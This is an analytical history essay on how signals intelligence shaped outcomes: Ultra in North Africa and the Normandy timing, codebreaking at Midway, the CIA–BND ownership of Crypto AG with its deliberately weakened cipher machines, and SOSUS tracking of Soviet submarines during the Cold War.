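Hinsley's argument for the delay begins in North Africa. In the early summer of 1942, Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army defeated the British at Gazala, in Libya, and drove them back into Egypt. Hinsley believed that only Ultra prevented Rommel from taking the rest of the country, and that if Egypt had fallen, Britain would have lost Malta too. The Allies finished conquering North Africa in May 1943, but he thought that without Egypt they would have needed until at least the summer of 1944 and would have had to postpone the Normandy landings of that June.

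The Allies might instead have given up on the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, as the Americans had always preferred. Hinsley answered that without Ultra the U-boats would have dominated the Atlantic in late 1941 and done far more damage in 1943. Allied shipbuilding would eventually have overcome the losses, but perhaps not in time for a landing before 1946. Even in 1945 the Allies would have faced finished coastal defences, jet aircraft and new types of U-boat.

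| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ultra helped stop Rommel in mid-1942 | Decrypts, orders and the British commander's view at the time |
| Losing Egypt would have cost the Allies at least a year in the Mediterranean | Conjecture |
| Ultra reduced convoy losses | Records, though other causes are hard to separate |
| U-boats would have delayed the landings until 1946 | Conjecture |
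| A later landing would have met stronger defences | Records of German weapons and plans, but conjecture about their effect |

The 1946 date depends mainly on the U-boats. The Normandy landings came thirteen months after the African campaign ended. If that campaign had lasted until the summer of 1944 and the same interval had followed, the landings would have come in the summer of 1945. The further delay to 1946 comes from the Atlantic, where escorts, aircraft and radar also helped to defeat the U-boats.

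### Rommel's supply ships

The evidence from North Africa is better because Rommel's supplies had to cross the Mediterranean by ship. In June 1941 Bletchley Park broke an Italian machine cipher that carried messages about these shipments. It decrypted 600 messages that July and 4,000 in July 1942. British forces used the information to attack the convoys, and the proportion of ships they sank rose from 20 to 50 per cent around the time of their November 1941 offensive. By the end of 1941 they had pushed Rommel back to El Agheila, in Libya.

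Germany then sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean and neutralised Malta. Bletchley Park was still reading the Italian cipher, but Hinsley judged that the decrypts had lost their value because Britain could no longer use Malta as a base for acting on them. Rommel also gained an information advantage from January to June 1942, when the Germans were reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. He attacked in January and won at Gazala in the early summer.

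According to Hinsley, from June 1942 British commanders in the Middle East received more timely intelligence than any other force in a land campaign of the war. They still lost the port of Tobruk and retreated to El Alamein while they were learning to use this intelligence. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, said at the time that without Ultra, Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo". Decrypts showed that Rommel's army had asked for maps of the main Egyptian cities. The request is good evidence of what the Axis expected, but it doesn't prove that Rommel would have succeeded.

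Once Britain had resupplied Malta, the attacks on shipping resumed. In the second half of August they destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 per cent of the fuel, and he abandoned his next offensive after two days. In October they destroyed 45 per cent of the cargo. The British found most of the ships through decrypts. To disguise this, they had an aircraft or submarine sight each ship before the attack and radio a report for the Axis to intercept. Hinsley said in a later talk that the Axis therefore believed Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aeroplanes.

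When the British attacked at El Alamein on 23 October, they had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel. Hinsley thought this mattered more than Ultra. The two causes overlap, because Ultra helped the British sink some of Rommel's equipment on its way to Africa, but the sinkings cannot explain most of the gap. Even if Rommel had lost 45 per cent of all his tanks and aircraft at sea, his force would have been only about 1.8 times as large (1 ÷ 0.55) had every one arrived, and the British would still have outnumbered it by almost three to one. The British also failed to cut off his retreat, despite a continuous supply of decrypts.

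### Good intelligence in Crete, Normandy and the Ardennes

The defenders of Crete had full details of the German airborne invasion before it began in May 1941. They inflicted heavy losses but still lost the island. Bletchley Park's staff strongly believed that commanders had misused their work, although by 1993 Hinsley suspected that the staff had been wrong. Keegan credited the victory to the German soldiers' "almost mindless courage", a phrase Raymond Carr quoted in a review for *The Spectator*.

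In other cases the Allies had useful intelligence but paid too little attention to it. Hinsley thought that if they had considered Ultra more carefully, they might have avoided the failed airborne operation at Arnhem in September 1944 and the setback in the Ardennes that December, when a German offensive surprised them. By then they were receiving far more Ultra than in 1942.

The Allies made good use of codebreaking before the Normandy landings. Their estimate of the 58 German divisions in the west was accurate in all but two important respects. They did not know exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was, which Hinsley called the decisive factor in their failure to take Caen in the first two days. They also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from two of the beaches. Hinsley used these gaps to argue that if the Allies had known much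 less, the landings would have been impracticable or would have failed. The gaps do show that missing intelligence hindered the Allies. But the landings succeeded despite them, so they are weak evidence that a less informed invasion would have failed altogether.

### Midway

Hinsley's estimate excluded the Pacific, which offers the best example of a battle decided by codebreaking. In the spring of 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto planned to attack Midway, an American atoll north-west of Hawaii, and destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. American codebreakers could tell that a large operation was coming, but the Japanese messages identified its target only as "AF". Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, thought AF was Oahu, the Hawaiian island where the fleet was based.

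The codebreakers suspected that AF, the target named in Japanese messages, was Midway, and *Intelligence in War: It Can Be Decisive* (Elder, 2006) describes how they tested this. They told the base by undersea cable to report over unencrypted radio that its water-distilling plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Nimitz still had to trust his intelligence staff, who had helped create the intelligence failure at Pearl Harbor six months earlier, as Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) points out.

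Nimitz also wanted to know where the Japanese carriers would be when his aircraft first found them. His intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, combined the decrypts with other information and predicted a bearing, a distance and a time. Nimitz recalled that Layton was wrong by only five degrees, five miles and five minutes, though *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) puts the error slightly higher. On 4 June three American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway. Their dive-bombers crippled three Japanese carriers that morning and a fourth in the afternoon, while the Americans lost one carrier.

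Luck helped the Americans. A group of dive-bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* found the Japanese by following a destroyer that had stayed behind to attack an American submarine. The group arrived at the same time as a squadron from *Yorktown* that had taken off more than an hour later, which Cox calls a complete coincidence. Keegan argued that if the two sides had made slightly different decisions, the burning carriers would have been American. But the Americans also had bad luck, since all the dive-bombers from their third carrier, *Hornet*, failed to find the Japanese fleet.

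Bongers and Torres (2017), in *Revisiting the Battle of Midway*, tested the role of luck with a mathematical model of carrier combat. In simplified form, it is

carriers lost = *k* × *h* × (*A* − *I*)

where *A* is the number of attacking aircraft that reach the enemy, *I* the number that defenders stop before they can release their weapons, *h* the average number of hits by each remaining aircraft, and *k* the number of carriers lost per hit. For the American attacks this gives

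0.3077 × 0.197 × (132 − 69) ≈ 3.8

Bongers and Torres then varied the probabilities at random in 100,000 simulations. Japan lost all four carriers in about half of them. If *Hornet*'s dive-bombers had found their targets, Japan would usually have lost all four in the first attack, with no American losses. With a fifth carrier, Japan still lost an average of 2.7 carriers and the United States 1.5. If Japan had found the American fleet earlier, it would have lost three or four carriers and the United States two.

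Bongers and Torres's model cannot establish their conclusion that Japan could never have won. They took the hit rates from the battle, so if the American pilots were exceptionally lucky that day, the model treats their results as average. They acknowledge this weakness. The model also assumes that the American carriers were already within range, so it cannot measure what codebreaking achieved by getting them there.

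Keegan thought that enemies who want a battle will find each other. The two fleets would probably have met eventually, since Yamamoto planned to draw out the American carriers. Without the decrypts, however, the Americans would have been responding to an attack on Midway instead of lying in wait for it.

The American force at Midway was the smaller one only when the two navies are compared as a whole, though Elder presents the battle as a victory by a smaller force. Yamamoto had spread out his ships, leaving the battleships several hundred miles behind the carriers. By Cox's count, 360 American aircraft, including those based on Midway, faced 248 Japanese. Wirtz (2026), in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?*, also blames Japan's decision to attack with four large carriers instead of six. One of the missing two was under repair after the battle of the Coral Sea in May, but the other was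 undamaged and lacked only a full air group. In a discussion on the website WW2DB, the historian Jonathan Parshall judged that with all six carriers, Japan probably would not have lost.

Codebreaking may therefore have decided the battle, even though it did not supply the force that won it. It let the Americans surprise the Japanese and concentrate the forces they had, and Yamamoto's choices made those forces sufficient. The effect on the wider war was smaller. According to HistoryNet, Parshall and his co-author Anthony Tully argue that the United States would have won the war even after a defeat at Midway, because by mid-1943 it was launching a large new carrier every two months. Cox replies that a defeat would have put President Roosevelt under great pressure to abandon the policy of beating Germany first.

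### Ferris, Keegan and Elder

John Ferris, a University of Calgary historian, reached a more sceptical view of Ultra after working in the secret files of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency whose wartime staff worked at Bletchley Park. He wrote the agency's authorised history, *Behind the Enigma* (2020). In the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, Ferris said that Bletchley "is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is" and noted that Germany had the advantage in codebreaking early in the war because British communications were so insecure. Hinsley's description of the Germans as completely outclassed fits most of the later war but not its first years.

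Ferris told the BBC that Britain could not have won the Falklands conflict of 1982 without GCHQ, because British commanders learned within hours what orders the Argentine forces had received. But he also said that intelligence never wins a war on its own. Keegan similarly calls intelligence "usually necessary but not a sufficient condition of victory", in a passage that the Hoover Institution review quotes.

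Elder, who wrote partly to rebut Keegan, agrees that intelligence alone won none of the battles he studied, but argues that the victors could not have used their forces so effectively without it. His example from the 1967 Six-Day War supports this better than Midway does, because Israel really was outnumbered in the air, with about 200 aircraft for all its fronts against more than 400 Egyptian ones. Israeli intelligence had learned the layout of Egypt's air bases and the daily routines of its pilots. In one morning Israel destroyed about 300 aircraft, most of them before they could take off.

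All five of Elder's battles were victories, however, so they cannot show how often good intelligence fails to prevent a defeat, as it did in Crete. Keegan's method tends to understate the role of intelligence because, as the Hoover Institution reviewer objected, no single cause will look decisive if a historian breaks a battle into enough of them. A fairer test is to consider what would have happened with the same forces but without the intelligence. The British would probably still have won at El Alamein, but the American carriers would probably not have been in position for the ambush at Midway.

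### Months or years

Ferris believes that codebreaking made the Allied victory easier and brought it forward by several months. He told CNN, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that claiming more is "just unrealistic". Hinsley's estimates were higher but inconsistent. In the 1993 talk, he first said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and "probably" four, but by the end he called four years only possible. A British Academy memoir records his lower personal estimate of certainly one year and perhaps two.

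Hinsley's estimate that codebreaking shortened the war by four years is very hard to defend, because it implies that the war in Europe would otherwise have lasted until 1949. The United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. When an audience member raised this in 1993, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not take the bomb into account, but conceded that the Allies might well have used it on Germany. His estimate also depends on when the Western Allies could have landed in France, although the Soviet Union might have defeated Germany before they landed. A saving of between several months and about a year is more plausible, though nobody can calculate it.

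Ultra also had some influence on the Soviet part of the war. A week after the German invasion, Britain began sending Moscow summaries of decrypted messages, pretending that they came from senior German officers through Switzerland. Around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park was also passing the decrypts themselves to Moscow. Hinsley did not estimate how much either source helped the Soviet army.

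Hinsley, Ferris and Keegan all conclude that the Allies would have won without Ultra. But if the lack of Ultra had delayed the Normandy landings by a year, Soviet troops might have occupied all of Germany before the Western Allies reached it, which could have changed the peace that followed.

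## Rigged cipher machines: Crypto AG, 1970 to 2018

For a few years after the Second World War, the United States and Britain could read the high-level ciphers of most governments, including allies. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed all its systems, and the codebreakers lost their most important target despite their skill. The Soviet Union also supplied new systems to North Korea. According to *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed history by the Dutch online Crypto Museum, the Americans could not read North Korean traffic during the Korean War.

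Most other countries' messages were still readable because they used machines made by Boris Hagelin, a Swedish manufacturer who had grown rich in the war by designing a portable cipher machine for the US Army. In the early 1950s Hagelin developed a stronger model, the CX-52, which defeated existing methods of attack. William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, persuaded him to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The CIA put this informal understanding into a written contract in 1960. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Hagelin's Swiss company, Crypto AG, for 25 million francs (about $5.75 million), with each taking half. They used a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that named no owner to hide the sale.

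### How a weakened machine works

When cipher machines became electronic, the agencies got their chance to rig them. An electronic machine generates a long string of ones and zeros, called the key stream, and adds it to the message bit by bit. The recipient's machine generates the same string and removes it. A shift register, a row of cells that hold one bit each, can produce the string. At every step the bits move along one place and the last one leaves the row. The machine fills the empty cell by adding the bits from a few chosen positions.

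A row of *n* cells can hold 2ⁿ patterns, but a row of zeros never changes, so the string starts to repeat after at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 16 cells that is 65,535 bits, or about 13,000 teleprinter characters of five bits each. A bad choice of positions makes it repeat much sooner, and a codebreaker then has two pieces of text enciphered with the same key. If *p* and *q* are the original pieces and *k* is the key stream,

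(p + k) + (q + k) = p + q

because in this arithmetic any bit added to itself gives zero. The key disappears, and the codebreaker can separate the two texts by guessing common words. German codebreakers had exploited the same kind of repetition in the Allied convoy cipher.

Real machines combined several registers to make the string far longer. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the American National Security Agency (NSA), saw that a skilled designer could build a circuit whose output seemed random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. The NSA then designed the cipher for Crypto AG's first electronic model, the H-460. Such rigging sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds, though the agencies still had to intercept the messages. The company made secure versions for friendly governments.

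### Why the weakness lasted

Codebreakers who attack a sound cipher can lose their access whenever the enemy changes it, as Britain did for ten months in 1942. Crypto AG's customers often changed their ciphers by buying the company's next model, which the NSA had also weakened. The company's annual sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two agencies spent the profits on other operations.

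Customers who found a fault usually complained to the manufacturer. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had discovered that the H-460 was weak, so the company fitted new ciphers that the NSA could still read with more computing power. In 1979 the Argentine navy found a flaw in a later model and accepted a repair that the NSA had designed. Changing suppliers did not always help either. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) lists several German cipher-equipment makers that the BND controlled, and when Egypt turned to an Austrian firm, the BND controlled that one too.

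Maintaining the access took constant work, because most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned the company and kept trying to improve its products. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened machines in Syria, and the NSA could no longer read the traffic. The company dismissed him in 1977. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher so strong that managers sold the 50 machines containing it to banks to keep them from governments. The agencies eventually recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, to design weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would not detect and that would look like human error if anyone found them.

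Even specialists with an inside tip could struggle to prove that a machine was rigged. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the company's former head of research went to the Swiss police in 1977, and the army's signals office obtained a suspect machine from a neighbouring country in 1982. A year later, the office had found a mismatch between the circuits and the user's manual, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

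### The leaked history and the independent evidence

The fullest account of the operation comes from the people who ran it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a 96-page CIA history completed in 2004 and on recollections that German officials compiled in 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both, but their source allowed them to publish only excerpts. Rumours of rigged machines had circulated for decades, and Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, pointed out that only the documents were new.

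The Swiss inquiry confirmed the central facts from separate files kept by Swiss intelligence. From autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service set out to read messages encrypted on these machines, and later did so with American consent. Meanwhile, it told the Swiss police, who were investigating the company, that it had no sign of foreign intelligence involvement. The inquiry had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, but found its details about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes wrong. The Swiss Federal Council (2021) also described the joint American and German ownership as fact in its formal reply.

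The size of the advantage is much less certain. Miller reported that Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring put the number at over sixty in *Operation Rubicon*. The two figures may count different things. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries named as targets in the leaked documents, and some customers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, received machines that were not rigged.

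At times in the 1980s, Crypto AG machines accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. This is a share of what the NSA managed to read, which was only part of what governments sent. The leaked papers also contain a counterfactual estimate. In 1977 the NSA read about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and without Crypto AG it would have read 29 per cent or less. On those figures the company supplied about half of the agency's success:

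(57 − 29) ÷ 57 ≈ 49 per cent

A comparison between manufacturers also shows that the rigging worked. Around 1980 the NSA could read 96 per cent of the traffic it intercepted from electronic machines that the agencies had influenced, but only about 7 per cent of that from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor they did not control. But all these numbers come from agencies that had reason to be proud of the operation, and the Swiss inquiry did not test them. The sources also disagree on simple totals. Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, gives 19,000 Iranian messages for the whole eight-year Iran–Iraq war, while Crypto Museum gives the same number for 1988 alone.

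### Camp David, Tehran, the Falklands and Libya

When Jimmy Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David for peace talks in 1978, the NSA monitored President Anwar Sadat's communications with Cairo. This must have been useful to a mediator, but the published accounts do not identify anything Carter did differently because of it.

After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Carter often asked the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, how Iran's leaders were reacting to American messages. Inman recalled being able to answer about 85 per cent of the time, because both the Iranians and the Algerian intermediaries used Crypto AG machines. Knowing what Iran's leaders thought of an offer did not enable Carter to make them accept it, and the hostages were held for 444 days.

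Accounts of the 1982 Falklands War disagree about who helped Britain. CIA historians wrote that the United States passed on intelligence from Argentina's Crypto AG machines, but gave no details. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help, and the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the ciphers. Either way, Britain benefited from the weak machines and had a naval task force in the South Atlantic that could act on the intelligence. The Argentines later suspected their equipment. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

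In April 1986 a bomb killed three people at a Berlin disco popular with American soldiers. President Ronald Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and justified them by describing messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. He said the embassy had received its orders a week before the attack. American analysts either read those orders in time and failed to prevent the bombing, or read them too late to help with anything but the retaliation. Reagan's speech also revealed that someone was reading Libya's messages, and Iran knew that it and Libya used the same cipher-machine supplier.

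### Suspicion and the spread of strong encryption

Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, after the air strikes, and in March 1992 they arrested him. The Daily Herald attributes the arrest to Iran's long-standing suspicion of the machines. Crypto Museum reports that Iran never mentioned rigged equipment in the charges and that the CIA later thought Iran wanted a prisoner to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Iran resumed buying from Crypto AG almost immediately, which fits the second explanation.

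Bühler knew nothing about the rigging. He came home in January 1993, after the BND had secretly supplied $1 million for his release, and began telling journalists about his suspicions. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. The affair also alarmed the Germans, who feared what their European partners would do if they learned that Germany had helped spy on them. That year the BND agreed to sell its half of the company to the CIA for about $17 million.

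The company had been in trouble before the arrest. It made no profit in 1987, as more governments developed their own cipher equipment, and by the mid-1990s it survived only on American money. The deeper cause was the spread of expertise in cipher design. In the 1950s a few government agencies had most of that expertise, and a foreign ministry could hardly tell a good machine from a bad one. From the 1970s, academics published research on public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The US government also adopted published encryption standards, beginning with the Data Encryption Standard. Outsiders could then study strong ciphers and learn to find weak ones.

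This knowledge reached Crypto AG's own staff. In February 1979 an engineer, Jürg Spörndli, showed that an attacker could break the company's newest machines with only 100 characters of known text. He had probably just attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. By the late 1980s the NSA expected it to become increasingly hard to design a weakness that would survive academic scrutiny. Later, cheap software gave even poor countries strong encryption without a specialist supplier. As the ability to protect messages spread, other governments could close the NSA's access without becoming good codebreakers themselves.

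The diffusion was slow. Many governments, especially in poorer countries, never got round to replacing their old machines, and those machines kept yielding intelligence after the business had failed. Former officials told Miller that the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. More than a dozen countries were still using its products two years later.

### Why access did not bring dominance

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected its links with the West. The rigging could work only on governments that lacked confidence in their own cipher designers and trusted a Swiss firm, and the strongest rivals of the United States were the least likely to meet those conditions. American analysts learned about Moscow and Beijing from other countries' reports of dealings with them, but could not read Soviet or Chinese orders this way.

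Reading a government's cables also reveals little that the government itself does not know. Iran was already a Crypto AG customer under the shah, an American ally, yet the United States failed to foresee the revolution that overthrew him in early 1979. The shah's opponents organised outside the state's cipher network, and his own officials misjudged them, so better decryption of those officials' messages would probably have led American analysts to the same mistakes.

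Sometimes Washington had information and did little with it. *CIA's Minerva Secret* (National Security Archive, 2020) shows that the South American dictatorships in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, used Crypto AG machines. A Washington Post investigation, republished by The Nation Thailand, reports no substantial American effort to expose or stop the campaign's killings. Protecting the source may have been one reason, since any public accusation could have warned customers that their messages were being read, as Reagan's did. Several of these governments were also American partners against communism, so better intelligence might not have changed American policy.

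Other countries also benefited. Britain received the results, and Sweden, Denmark, France and the Netherlands learned to break many of the same ciphers. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how to break one of the company's machines. Anyone who finds a deliberate flaw can exploit it, so the NSA had a smaller lead over other capable codebreakers than over Crypto AG's customers.

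The advantage compounded to some extent. According to former officials, the CIA used money from Crypto AG to buy a second cipher company and support a third. This could give it access to more countries that bought foreign machines, but not to those that built their own. The CIA's historians credited the operation with helping the United States prevail in the Cold War. It may well have improved American diplomacy in dozens of countries, but the published record does not identify any decision through which it changed the balance with Moscow.

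## Tracking Soviet submarines in the Cold War

The Soviet Union built its own cipher machines to protect its messages, but it could not stop its submarines from making noise. From the 1950s, the US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. By the 1960s some carried nuclear missiles, so finding them could weaken the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

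### How SOSUS located a submarine

SOSUS relied on a layer of the deep ocean that traps low-frequency sound and carries it great distances. In 1948 the American scientists Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel reported that the sound of four pounds of TNT exploding in this layer would probably travel 10,000 miles. According to *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, Bell Labs began work on SOSUS in October 1950. By 1958 the Navy had arrays off both American coasts and Hawaii. The network had 22 installations by 1974 and 36 by 1981, some of them in Iceland, Norway and Japan.

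An early array had 40 hydrophones, or underwater microphones, along 1,000 feet of cable. Sound from one side reached them at slightly different times, and a shore station could use those delays to work out the direction of the source.

At long range the ocean's noise drowns out a submarine, so the Navy split the sound into narrow frequency bands. A submarine's pumps, turbines and propellers produce steady tones at particular frequencies, while background noise occurs at all frequencies. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 hertz, a filter one hertz wide removes 99 per cent of it but keeps all of a tone within its band.

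Averaging over time helps too. If the noise in a band has average power *x*, the random error in the mean of *n* independent measurements is about

x/√n

A tone with a tenth of the noise's power can't be detected in one measurement. Averaging 2,500 measurements reduces the error to 2% of the noise's power, which makes the tone five times larger than the error. In a one-hertz band this takes about 42 minutes. Early tests without narrowband analysis detected surface ships at roughly 100 miles, but with it the same arrays could sometimes detect a submarine across an ocean.

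A single array gives a bearing, and the bearings from two or more arrays cross near the submarine. A one-degree error shifts the bearing line by 17 kilometres at a range of 1,000 kilometres, and by 52 kilometres at 3,000. Finabel (2026), a European army cooperation body, puts the radius of uncertainty at about 97 kilometres when the system was at its peak. This gives an area of nearly 30,000 square kilometres, about the size of Belgium. Patrol aircraft then searched the area with sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones that report by radio, and often spent hours chasing merchant ships or marine life.

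### Why the Americans heard more and made less noise

The Navy also needed the means to interpret what its hydrophones picked up. Shore stations could separate the frequencies with computers too big for any ship or aircraft. Those computers could examine only a limited number of tones, so analysts had to know which ones to look for. American submarines followed Soviet ones and recorded their sounds, which the Navy collected in a library. Analysts identified the first Soviet nuclear submarines, for example, by the ratio between their turbine and propeller tones. They also combined SOSUS bearings with radio direction-finding, as the Submarine Tracking Room had done in the Second World War.

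Geography also helped, because Soviet submarines had to pass through a few gaps to reach the open ocean, and American allies owned much of the nearby coast. The lead was therefore partly in territory and money.

American submarines became quieter because the Navy practised tracking them. Early nuclear submarines were loud, since their reactor pumps ran continuously. In 1961 SOSUS tracked the American missile submarine *George Washington* across the Atlantic. Designers tried to build boats that SOSUS could not detect, and the system also revealed worn machinery on boats already in service. The Thresher class, which entered service in the early 1960s, carried its engines on a flexible raft that kept vibrations from reaching the hull. The raft made the boats larger, more expensive and a few knots slower.

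None of this relied on secret science. Robert Morse, the Navy's research chief, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic in the technology" and that the Soviet Union could take the same steps. The difficulty was workmanship. When the submarine *Gurnard* turned out surprisingly noisy, the Navy found many small faults in parts from suppliers but no design flaw.

The American lead built on itself for a time. A quieter submarine can detect fainter sounds and follow a target more closely, so it brings back better recordings, which make SOSUS more effective. Cote reports that by some measures the American advantage was larger in the early 1970s than a decade before, partly because the Soviet Union had put so little effort into quieting its submarines.

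### The record at sea

In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, roughly 6,000 kilometres away. That October five Soviet submarines sailed from the Kola Peninsula towards Cuba, and the Americans did not detect them until the submarines met the ships enforcing the blockade. These were diesel boats, which are loud only while their engines are running.

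The Yankee class, which appeared in 1968, was easier to follow because its missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so it had to sail far into the Atlantic. A Russian account quoted in IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* puts the journey to the patrol areas at 11 to 13 days at 12 to 14 knots, and describes this as the time of greatest vulnerability. SOSUS directed American attack submarines to the Yankees as they passed, and some followed a Yankee for its whole patrol. If an American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the Yankee again.

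On 17 March 1978 the American submarine *Batfish*, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted a Soviet Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea. According to the Submarine Force Museum, Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had indicated that the Yankee was about to sail, and the SOSUS array off Norway detected it as it rounded the North Cape. The Navy has released heavily censored reports of only two such operations, so outsiders cannot tell what share of Soviet patrols the Navy followed.

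### How the Soviet Union answered

The most effective Soviet countermeasure to SOSUS was a longer-range missile. From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed 42 Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could fly about 3,500 to 4,500 miles. The submarines could strike the United States from the Barents Sea without passing the SOSUS barriers, and Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them there. These defended waters became known as bastions. SOSUS still worked, but the most important targets no longer came within its reach.

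Soviet commanders learned how exposed their submarines were from the Walker spy ring. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and later recruited relatives and a friend. In the late 1970s, Soviet exercises shifted from distant operations to defending missile submarines, which puzzled American analysts. Cote writes that the Navy understood why when it broke the ring in 1981, although the FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985. Walker's information probably encouraged the move to bastions but is unlikely to have started it, because a missile ready in 1973 must have been in development for years. The leak showed Soviet planners that they needed a countermeasure, but it did not provide one or give the Soviet Union an equivalent to SOSUS.

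Quieter Soviet submarines were a case of diffusion, because Soviet shipyards acquired skills that American yards already had, and also a countermeasure, because they made SOSUS less useful. The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, surprised the US Navy with its low noise. It probably had rafted machinery like the Thresher's, which suggests an American lead of about 17 years. The Navy had expected to lose its advantage much sooner. Its technical staff had predicted that the Deltas would be quiet by 1976, and one official admitted that they "lost a lot of credibility" when this proved wrong. The Soviet navy had trouble imposing strict quality control on shipyards that answered to other powerful ministries.

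Imported machine tools helped the Soviet Union make its submarines quieter still. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine breached Western export controls by supplying computer-controlled milling machines that could cut quieter propellers. These machines cannot explain why the Victor III was quieter, because it was already at sea, and in 1984 the head of the US Navy testified that towed arrays could still detect that class by its propeller tones. The Akula class of the mid-1980s combined quiet machinery with better propellers and could elude SOSUS. One officer recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to track a single submarine.

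These responses strained Soviet resources. Attack submarines that guarded the bastions could not hunt Allied shipping, which suited the US Navy. *SOSUS Contribution to the Economic Collapse of the Soviet Union*, published by IUSSCAA, an association of the system's veterans, argues that the expense of quieting added to the burden that brought down the Soviet economy. Quieting was surely a burden, but it was only one item in an enormous military budget, so its expense is weak evidence that SOSUS helped to end the Cold War.

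### Could the United States have prevented Soviet retaliation?

In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles with considerable success. They argue that second-strike forces, which are meant to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, were "far more vulnerable" than most analysts admit. Most analysts assumed that submarines and mobile missiles were too hard to find for an enemy to destroy them first.

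The years of the Yankee-class submarines best support this view. In peacetime, the Soviet Union kept 80 to 90 per cent of its roughly 65 missile submarines in port, leaving about 7 to 13 at sea. A nuclear attack could have destroyed the ones in port, and American forces could often follow the others.

Finding most of them would still not have been enough. If ten submarines were at sea and the Navy had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, independently of the rest, its chance of sinking all ten would have been

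0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A Yankee submarine carried 16 missiles, so even one that survived could have destroyed several cities. The Soviet Union also relied mainly on land-based nuclear missiles, which SOSUS could not detect.

The bastions made a sudden disarming attack at sea even less likely. The American plan for the 1980s was to send attack submarines into them at the start of a conventional war. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe its aim as putting pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a global war. Such a hunt would have taken weeks. If *T* is the time needed to sweep an area once, the chance that a random search finds a given moving submarine by time *t* is

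P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 American submarines each detected everything within a strip 10 kilometres wide while moving at 5 knots. They would need about 31 days to cover the 1.4 million square kilometres of the Barents Sea. The chance of finding a given target would be about 61 per cent after 30 days and 85 per cent after 60. Soviet leaders would have seen their force shrinking and could have fired the remaining missiles.

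Most outside experts doubted that the plan would work, because shallow water shortens detection ranges and Soviet submarines were becoming quieter. Cote is more optimistic, because American submarines might have reached the Soviet ports before the missile submarines left and then had only to watch the exits. At least three times in the 1980s, the Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow. The Soviet navy behaved cautiously, as if it took the threat seriously, but that is better evidence of its fears than of what the Americans could have done.

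Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research and stressed that they had set explicit limits on their claims, but expected critics to object to how often they wrote "could" and "likely". Long and Green show that the United States could find more than textbook accounts suggested, but not that it could have attacked without suffering retaliation. The fact that deterrence held doesn't show whether it could have, since American leaders may never have wanted to attack.

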